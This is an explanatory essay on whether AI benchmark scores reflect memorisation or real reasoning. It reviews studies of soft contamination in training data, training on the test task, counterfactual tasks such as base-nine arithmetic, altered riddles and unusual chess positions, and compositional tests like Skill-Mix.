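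Results on other benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement is real. On the main part of FrontierCode, a set of tasks written by the maintainers of open-source projects, Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.5%. The three models rank in the same order on Pro. ProgramBench is less similar to bug fixing, since a model has to rebuild a whole program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without seeing the original code. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many sessions it had, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8.

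These gains are consistent with both a general improvement in programming and targeted training. Brand and Denain note that public datasets of GitHub bug reports and fixes already exist, and automatic tests can provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Such training could raise scores on both Pro and FrontierCode, so gains on both support the argument from breadth little more than a gain on one would.

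## Test questions found in an open training corpus

Unlike the leading AI companies, the Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its Olmo 3 model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched this data for exact copies of benchmark questions and for soft contamination, where a question appears in different words.

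Developers usually filter test questions out of their training data by matching wording. GPT-3's filter, for example, looked for any run of 13 words that a training document shared with a test question. A filter like this misses a question that someone has reworded, translated or made slightly more general.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data. This included a random 1% of the pretraining data, which is mostly general text and code, and all of the finetuning data, a smaller and more selective set used at the end of training.

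The researchers first used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Two embeddings can be compared by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each benchmark question, the researchers kept the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge up to 100 of these from each of five datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs that Flash had accepted.

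A training text counts as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the question. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python tasks, is to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. MBPP's solution keeps a stack of lists still to be unpacked, while the training text has a function that calls itself whenever it finds a nested list. The two programs share very little wording, but a model that has learned either one can do the task.

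The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a website for programming contests. The researchers then ran the published filters of several AI companies on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and together they removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

These numbers depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. One MBPP task asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string of digits. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that 10001 becomes −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 and the answer is 3. Noticing this takes some skill. Other duplicates,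 such as the formula for the volume of a sphere, are so elementary that any large collection of code would contain them. A developer who removed every duplicate of this sort would remove material that teaches programming along with the leaked questions.

The CodeForces figure is also less certain than the MBPP one. Spiesberger and colleagues call both figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and Flash missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But the CodeForces figure could be too high. With up to 500 candidates each, the 468 problems make at most 234,000 pairs, and the judges confirmed 1,150 of them, about 0.5%. If they wrongly accepted 3 pairs in every 1,000, about 700 of the 1,150 would be errors. The researchers checked 190 pairs by hand across both benchmarks, too few to rule this out. For MBPP,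 about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, so a few errors would make little difference.

They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed this. The model's ZebraLogic score rose 4.5 points during that stage, from 28.4% to 32.9%. It had risen 10.4 points in the previous stage, where the search found no copies. Having half of a test in the training data may therefore add only a few points to the score.

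### Training on the duplicates

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from that half (the "seen" half), the questions in the other half (the "unseen" half), and a control benchmark.

Their main example was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, each with two suspects. A language model writes each mystery as a long story from a logical outline of the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. To make duplicates, the researchers had a model write new stories from the same outlines, sometimes after changing the details about the innocent suspect.

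| Benchmark and control | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | New stories, innocent suspect changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, with ARC | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
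| MBPP, with HumanEval | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Reworded tasks with new solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 21 points on both halves. It had not trained on any version of the mysteries in the unseen half, so stored answers cannot explain its gain there. Its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues interpret this pattern as shallow generalisation.

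The model probably learned a method for solving these stories, such as checking each suspect for means, motive and opportunity. Worse worked solutions helped less. With solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which is worse at MuSR than Opus 4.5, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%.

The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the training material, so the model improved on them through practice on the same type of mystery. Training on newly invented mysteries might have helped just as much, but the researchers do not report that comparison. They did finetune Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that were closest to MuSR without being duplicates, and its score hardly changed. But none of those texts resembled a MuSR mystery, so the result does not separate the effect of duplicates from that of ordinary practice.

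The evidence that the gains are shallow is also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard to show an improvement in its reasoning. ARC, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. Only HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was both relevant and well within the model's ability. Both are sets of short Python tasks, and training on reworded MBPP tasks carried over to HumanEval, raising the score from 55.3% to 67.0%. That gain was larger than the one on the unseen half of MBPP, although both gains are uncertain by several points.

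Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks did not raise the HumanEval score. The reworded material contained several solutions to each task, with a comment explaining every line, so it may just have taught programming well.

### A more realistic dose

Half a benchmark is a lot to train on, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common duplicates are in practice. For a given MBPP task, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. Their 10,000 finetuning examples included four duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries, 500 in total. They trained three models on this mixture ten times over, and trained each model separately on a clean version for comparison.

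| Model | Unseen half, clean training | Unseen half, with duplicates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

Olmo 3's gain is the least convincing. Halfway through training, there was no difference between its two versions, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, about the score expected from guessing between two suspects. Both Qwen models already showed significant gains at the halfway point.

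The dose may be too high for most benchmarks because it is based on very basic programming tasks, which are far more common in training data than contest problems or murder mysteries. By the same arithmetic, duplicates of MBPP's 257 test tasks would make up about 10% of all training examples, unless many examples match several tasks at once. A benchmark score might therefore rise by 10 or 11 points if the questions were as common in training data as MBPP's, but this is not an estimate of how inflated any published score is.

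Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that part of the general rise in reasoning scores comes from soft contamination, but they did not test this. They warn that readers could mistake their work for a "debunking" of what language models can do. They consider the benchmark gains "confounded (and so partially shallow)", not "illusory". The MuSR results support this view, because a model that solves 87% of mysteries it has never seen is good at that type of mystery, even if it has learned little else. The researchers also point out that they could find the duplicates only because Olmo's developers were so open, and the duplicates are therefore no reason to think that Olmo's data is worse than anyone else's.

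### Practice questions that included the test

In July 2026, people outside the project found soft contamination in another open model, Soofi S, trained by a German consortium. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the consortium had deliberately added rephrased practice questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks to teach the model the test formats. The science benchmark GPQA has no training set, but its test questions are stored under the label "train", and the consortium's software selected questions by label. Soofi S therefore trained on rephrased GPQA test questions, including those in GPQA Diamond, in English and German.

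Nobody noticed the test questions during training. The model's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points without a sudden jump, much as its scores on other tests did. The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison, which left their ranking unchanged. One member also tested the model on questions it had kept private, and the results agreed with the public ones.

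The consortium now compares its training data with all test questions, whatever their labels. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, by meaning as well as wording. Such checks still seem to be rare. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine reports on well-known models, and only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check by meaning, without giving details.

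### Training on the test task

Soofi's developers leaked the GPQA questions into the training data by accident, but they added the other practice questions on purpose. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task", which covers any use of knowledge about the tests in deciding how to train a model. Developers can do this through targeted training or, less directly, by trying several mixtures of web text and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores. A freshly written test such as GSM1k would not reveal training on the test task.

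Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. With the same pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it again. The practice consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models led the other older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar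 to the newer models' original lead.

The form of the question also mattered. Researchers usually test models on ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. In that form, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options under letters, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the options were not listed. If that lead had come from memorised answers or greater knowledge, some of it should have remained. The newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering questions in the multiple-choice format.

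Practice does not explain all of the progress. The comparison is between models with equal pretraining computation, and models with more of it still did better after all of them had practised. Computation then accounted for almost all the differences between models, about 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The practice for MMLU came to only 30 million tokens, while even the least-trained models had already been trained on 300 billion, so it can hardly have taught them the 57 subjects in the test. It more likely helped them use what they had already learned.

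The findings give evidence both for and against the argument from breadth. Practising for several tests at once can make scores rise together, as in Epoch AI's contingent explanation. But among models given equal practice, more pretraining still raised scores on both an exam of factual knowledge and a test of arithmetic reasoning, so differences in practice do not explain those gains. The study included no reasoning models and nothing released after mid-2024, so the balance between the two effects may be different today.

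Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers therefore recommend giving all models the same training on the task before comparing them, but outsiders cannot easily do this with models that companies keep closed. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

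### Tracing answers to documents

Two further studies start from a model's answers and ask which training documents lie behind them.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) used Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. The researchers looked for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often both occurred in the same training document. If "capital of Hungary" occurs in 1,000 documents and 400 of those also contain "Budapest", the estimated probability of the answer given the question is 0.4. They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that the model gave to the answers.

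They call a high correlation "distributional memorisation". It means only that the model tends to give answers that often accompany such questions in its training data, which is looser than storing a copy of a question. The effect was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, where the correlation was above 0.35. It was weaker for MMLU and not significant for translation or GSM8K. In larger models, the effect was stronger for TriviaQA but weaker for MMLU.

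It is unsurprising that recalling facts depends on memory. The GSM8K result would be more interesting, but the Pythia models got less than 5% of those problems right, so it is weak evidence about how models that can solve them do it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing types of maths question that their models got right at least 80% of the time. These were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. They compared 40 maths questions with 40 factual ones, using two models from Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

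For each question, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to the model's answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence ≈ aᵀH⁻¹d

Here d is the direction in which training on the document moves the model's adjustable numbers, and a is the direction that would most quickly make the answer more probable. H corrects for the training data constraining some combinations of those numbers much more tightly than others. A document has a large positive influence if, after this correction, it moves the model towards the answer.

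The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to maths questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere among the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, and some of the most influential documents gave the formula for a slope or a program to calculate it. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures they had learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

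The researchers searched only a small sample of the pretraining data and none of the finetuning data, where a developer would be most likely to put practice questions. But they looked for both factual and mathematical answers in the same sample, so its size cannot easily explain the difference between the two results.

This is good evidence against memorisation for simple maths, but also evidence of pattern matching by structure, since the models reused a method on new numbers. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a document that teaches how to calculate a slope could count as a duplicate of every slope question. They therefore treat as contamination something close to what the other study describes as the source of reasoning.

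These results provide little evidence of a general ability, because Ruis and colleagues found shared influence only among questions of the same type. Computer code was unusually common among the most influential documents for all the maths tasks, which might mean that models can learn several skills from some material. But code was also unusually common among the documents that made the right answers less likely.

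## Familiar tasks with the rules changed

GSM1k used new questions but kept the old rules. A harsher test, called a counterfactual task, keeps the reasoning of a familiar task but changes one of its conventions, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on stored answers should fail, but one that has learned a general method should be able to adapt it.

### Adding in base nine

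Wu, Qiu and colleagues made this approach well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on counterfactual versions of 11 tasks, the simplest of which was adding two-digit numbers in base nine.

In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89, but in base nine the answer is 100. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so "10" means nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. (Converted to base ten, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) The method is the same as in base ten, except that we carry at nine. A model that answers 89 has ignored the change of base. A sum like 23 + 45 would not reveal this mistake, because the answer is 68 in both bases.

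With an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine.

To check whether GPT-4 failed because it did not understand base nine, Wu and colleagues described the base in the same way and asked for the number that comes after a given one. For example, 30 comes after 28. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it usually knew when to carry but often did not do so in a sum. The table shows its scores on some of the other tasks, each with a similar check.

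| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal (guessing gives 50%) | Knights and bishops swap places at the start | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | The numbers on the three cards must be two alike and one different | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
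| Drawing logical conclusions | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

In the chess test, GPT-4 could always say where the knights and bishops now stood, but it was barely better than chance at judging which moves were legal. The logic score fell least, perhaps because the change was easy to undo. If a puzzle about dogs becomes a puzzle about headphones, a model can swap the word back and solve the familiar version.

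GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training data probably contains far more examples in those bases. A model with a fully general method would not need the extra examples.

GPT-4 did more than recite answers. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples before each question, its score for adding two-digit numbers in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. There are more than 5,000 such sums, so the examples could not have supplied the answers. They must have helped GPT-4 apply a method it already had, at least in part. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to the remaining gap between base nine and base ten, where GPT-4 scored 99.9% with the same number of examples.

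### Reasoning models and redefined symbols

Reasoning models have more room to work out the consequences of a new rule, but they can also avoid the rule by translating the problem into a familiar form. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints several responses to the sum 66 + 50 in base seven. One contains a plan to convert both numbers to base ten (48 + 35 = 83) and then convert the total back, which gives 146. This method is valid in every base, but it means that a right answer doesn't show whether the model can carry at seven.

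Translation is harder when the new rule applies at every step of a long task. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models a small version of the programming language C and formal rules for what each instruction does. Spelling out the usual rules helped several models. Changing what the instructions meant made performance fall sharply, but so did giving the models programs with many steps, so not all of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar rules.

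*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found the same weakness in open models built for coding and reasoning, which did especially badly when familiar keywords swapped meanings. In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), three leading models kept reverting to the standard meanings of logical operators that the prompt had redefined. That test had only 30 tasks, which were designed as traps.

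Sometimes a model ignores a much simpler change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that were given a simplified card-guessing problem but instead solved a familiar, more complicated one with two cards. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a small model with 7 billion parameters lost nearly half of its score, falling from 74.8% to 41.2%, when the questions stated rules that contradicted what it had learned.

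Written reasoning therefore does not reliably stop a model from following an old convention. These studies are weaker evidence of how often this happens in the strongest models of late 2026, since two of them tested only open or small models.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared models with people on a similar problem. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because there are only three people: a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there can be four people.

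Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. A hundred adults each answered three original and three altered riddles, with no time limit. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made sense.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
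| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong. People tended to make the opposite mistake and take a real riddle literally. A habit of literal thinking alone would help people with the altered riddles, so their 80.5% score on those does not prove that they judged each question on its merits. Better evidence is that they looked for a trick in 63.3% of the original riddles but only 11.6% of the altered ones, while the models' rate fell from 82.7% to 49.7%.

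The researchers also gave models the first 40% of each original riddle to complete, the same kind of test that had exposed Qwen's recall of MATH-500. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if models retrieve the famous answer even when it no longer fits.

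But Gemini had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus and still solved 86% of the altered ones, so a model doesn't have to use an answer it has memorised.

None of the models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results describe quick answers. The same models might have noticed the fourth fish if they had worked through the problem first. The question "How is that possible?" also suggests that there is a trick. People saw the same words, but each saw several riddles in a row and could notice that some were straightforward, while the models saw each riddle on its own.

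### Strange positions in chess

Chess allows a different comparison, in which the rules stay the same and only the situation becomes less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made 500 positions of each of three types:

- Familiar positions come from standard openings and appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
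- Intermediate positions arise after ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly occur in a real game.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to recommend the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then estimated, in pawns, how much the move had worsened the player's position. An illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns, which was also the maximum for a legal move.

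| Model | Average loss: familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | Illegal moves: familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

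(The GPT-5 figures use a different notation for moves from the other two rows, so small differences between companies mean little.)

Pleiss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In unfamiliar positions, even the legal moves made by these two models and by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than random legal moves. GPT-5 did better than random when it was given more reasoning.

Move quality is hard to compare across the three types because some positions are more dangerous than others. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of 0.04 pawns per move on the easiest type and 0.54 on the hardest, about 14 times as much. The ratio for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was similar, at about 15. A rise in losses from one type to another is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on memory.

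Pleiss and colleagues rely more on the illegal moves, since a bishop moves the same way wherever it stands. This is a better argument, but the three types also differ in how often the player to move is in check. This is the case in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has to deal with the threat to the king at once, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are illegal.

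Being in check explains nearly all of the illegal moves that GPT-5 still made with moderate reasoning. In unfamiliar positions, 21.9% of its moves were illegal when it was in check, compared with 0.9% when it was not. For weaker models, unfamiliarity also seems to matter. Excluding all positions with a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

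Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves is partly due to the answer format. The prompt required a short structured answer, but Claude often began to reason in ordinary prose. In 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and nearly all of those answers would have counted as illegal because they contained no move. In the other 300 positions, 54.3% of its moves were illegal.

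Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each thousand tokens of it reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and only 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. Reduction per token seems the wrong measure, because GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on an unfamiliar position, and a harder problem will usually need more work for the same proportional gain. In unfamiliar positions, which no model could have memorised, reasoning helped far more than new model generations did. Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss in these positions by 65% in total, while without reasoning, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o reduced the loss by 9% and the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by another 6%.

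### Longer versions of a known puzzle

Output limits were also part of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple paper that made several puzzles larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew, even when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

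Critics replied that some of the answers were too long for the models to write. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. They also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. These objections explain part of the collapse, but not why some models made a wrong move early on, sometimes earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one.

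A sudden collapse in accuracy does not show that a model lacks the method. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error in about 36% of attempts (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36), and the 4,095 moves for twelve disks in under 2%. The results are better evidence about how reliably models carry out long procedures than about whether they have memorised them.

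### People and unfamiliar versions

People are also slower and less accurate when a convention changes. Most adults would make mistakes in base nine, and nobody concludes from this that they have only memorised their sums. Wu and colleagues reply that people can adapt if they have enough time, but they did not test any people. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players either, but they cite an experiment in which players looked for checks on boards with unfamiliar letters in place of the usual symbols. The players slowed down but made errors less than 1% of the time. This partly supports the view that people still follow the rules in unfamiliar settings, though spotting a check is much easier than choosing a move.

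Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extend the objection by arguing that people, too, answer everyday questions by matching patterns, so irrelevant details affect people and models in similar ways. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a choice of two endings. In one, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. It should get colder because it is not on the stove, but both people and models tend to choose "warmer".

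The wording greatly affected accuracy. When the soup became coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but when it became stew, fewer than 1% did. Both people and models were better at saying where Chicago is after someone turns around than where a painting is.

People averaged 71%. A second group often repeated its mistakes when it saw the same questions again, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, averaged 61%. Its results across question types correlated with people's at 0.89.

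To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relations that should matter, such as north or south. Switching off the first group made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second had less effect.

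This is good evidence that matching on content makes models resemble people. It is only indirect evidence about people, since two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be sensible guesses about what the writer meant. A reader told about soup and then about a stove may reasonably assume the two are connected.

The comparison with people fits the strongest models less well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, and their answers matched people's less closely because they avoided many common mistakes. The riddle study also shows that people and models can have opposite tendencies. Even so, part of the objection is hard to dismiss, because if people also do worse on a changed version, a model's drop cannot by itself show that the model does not reason. Researchers need to know how far people's scores would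 drop on the same questions, and of the changed-rule tests above, only the riddle study measured this.

### What a partial drop supports

Suppose that a model had only stored the answers to ordinary sums. On base-nine sums where the two bases give different answers, it would score close to zero. If it had full command of carrying, it would do nearly as well as in base ten, apart from any extra difficulty. GPT-4's 38.6% fits neither description, and nor does the 88.4% it reached with examples. It probably had a method that worked in more than one base, but its habits from base ten often got in the way. (How a model computes a sum internally is a separate question.)

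An average can also hide very different cases. On the altered riddles, one leading model nearly always adapted and another usually did not. In unfamiliar chess positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning followed the rules almost perfectly except when it was in check. Saying that "models lose a third of their score" describes neither result well. It is more useful to ask which changes a model fails to follow, and whether more reasoning or a few examples would fix those failures.

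When a model scores lower on a changed version of a task, the size of the drop shows how far its usual score overstates its ability. GPT-4 lost 16 points when the premises of logic problems became absurd and 60 when the number base in arithmetic changed, so anyone arguing from breadth can't correct every benchmark score by the same amount. The remaining score is evidence against stored answers and matching by wording, because both would usually lead to the old answer.

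This evidence does much less to rule out matching by structure. Textbooks explain other number bases, and swapping knights and bishops gives a starting position in a known chess variant. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that were less common than the usual ones, not entirely new. A developer could also train a model on base-nine sums, and its success on them would then be little evidence of how it handles other rule changes. Stronger evidence would require rules that nobody had used before the test, such as those of an invented language.

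## Tests built from new combinations

Some researchers have built tests with so many possible questions that a model's training data could include at most a small share of them.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of memorisation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, and a machine stores them all. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any conversation test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent, because what produces the behaviour also matters.

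Block didn't think anyone could build the machine. Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in an exchange. There are then 10³⁰ possible exchanges of 30 words and 10⁸⁰ of 80 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated how much a language model can store. The researchers trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by storing them. As the training data grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. If this also holds for much larger models, one with a trillion parameters can store about 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. A table of 10³⁰ exchanges would need over 10¹⁷ times as much space, even at one bit per entry.

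So no real model is Block's machine, but a benchmark is much smaller than the set of all conversations. GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and their solutions would take up a tiny part of a large model's capacity, and Qwen's word-for-word completions of MATH-500 show that models do store test material. Counting the possible questions can rule out memorisation only if the test has a huge number of them.

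### Random skills on a random topic

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is a test of this kind. A program picks k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor, red herring and spatial reasoning, and one of 100 topics, such as sewing or beekeeping. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry, so each one will have appeared separately in any model's training data.

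In one task, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using four skills: metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (applying a general tendency to a particular case). It wrote as a duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The duellist claimed to be nimble, like most people of such renown, and blamed any defeat on "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy". The researchers also took the test themselves, and averaged over seven minutes on each question with four skills.

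A text gets full marks if it shows every skill, stays on the topic, makes sense and has no more than k − 1 sentences. GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. The table gives the share of 100 combinations for which at least one of a model's three attempts got full marks. In the stricter version, the researchers left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

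| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 16% | 2% | 1% | – | – |

With six skills in the ordinary version, GPT-4 still earned about 84% of the points for individual skills. If it had shown each skill 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would have shown all six about 35% of the time (0.84⁶), not far above the 29% in the table. Its decline therefore doesn't mean that it lost the ability to combine skills at some point.

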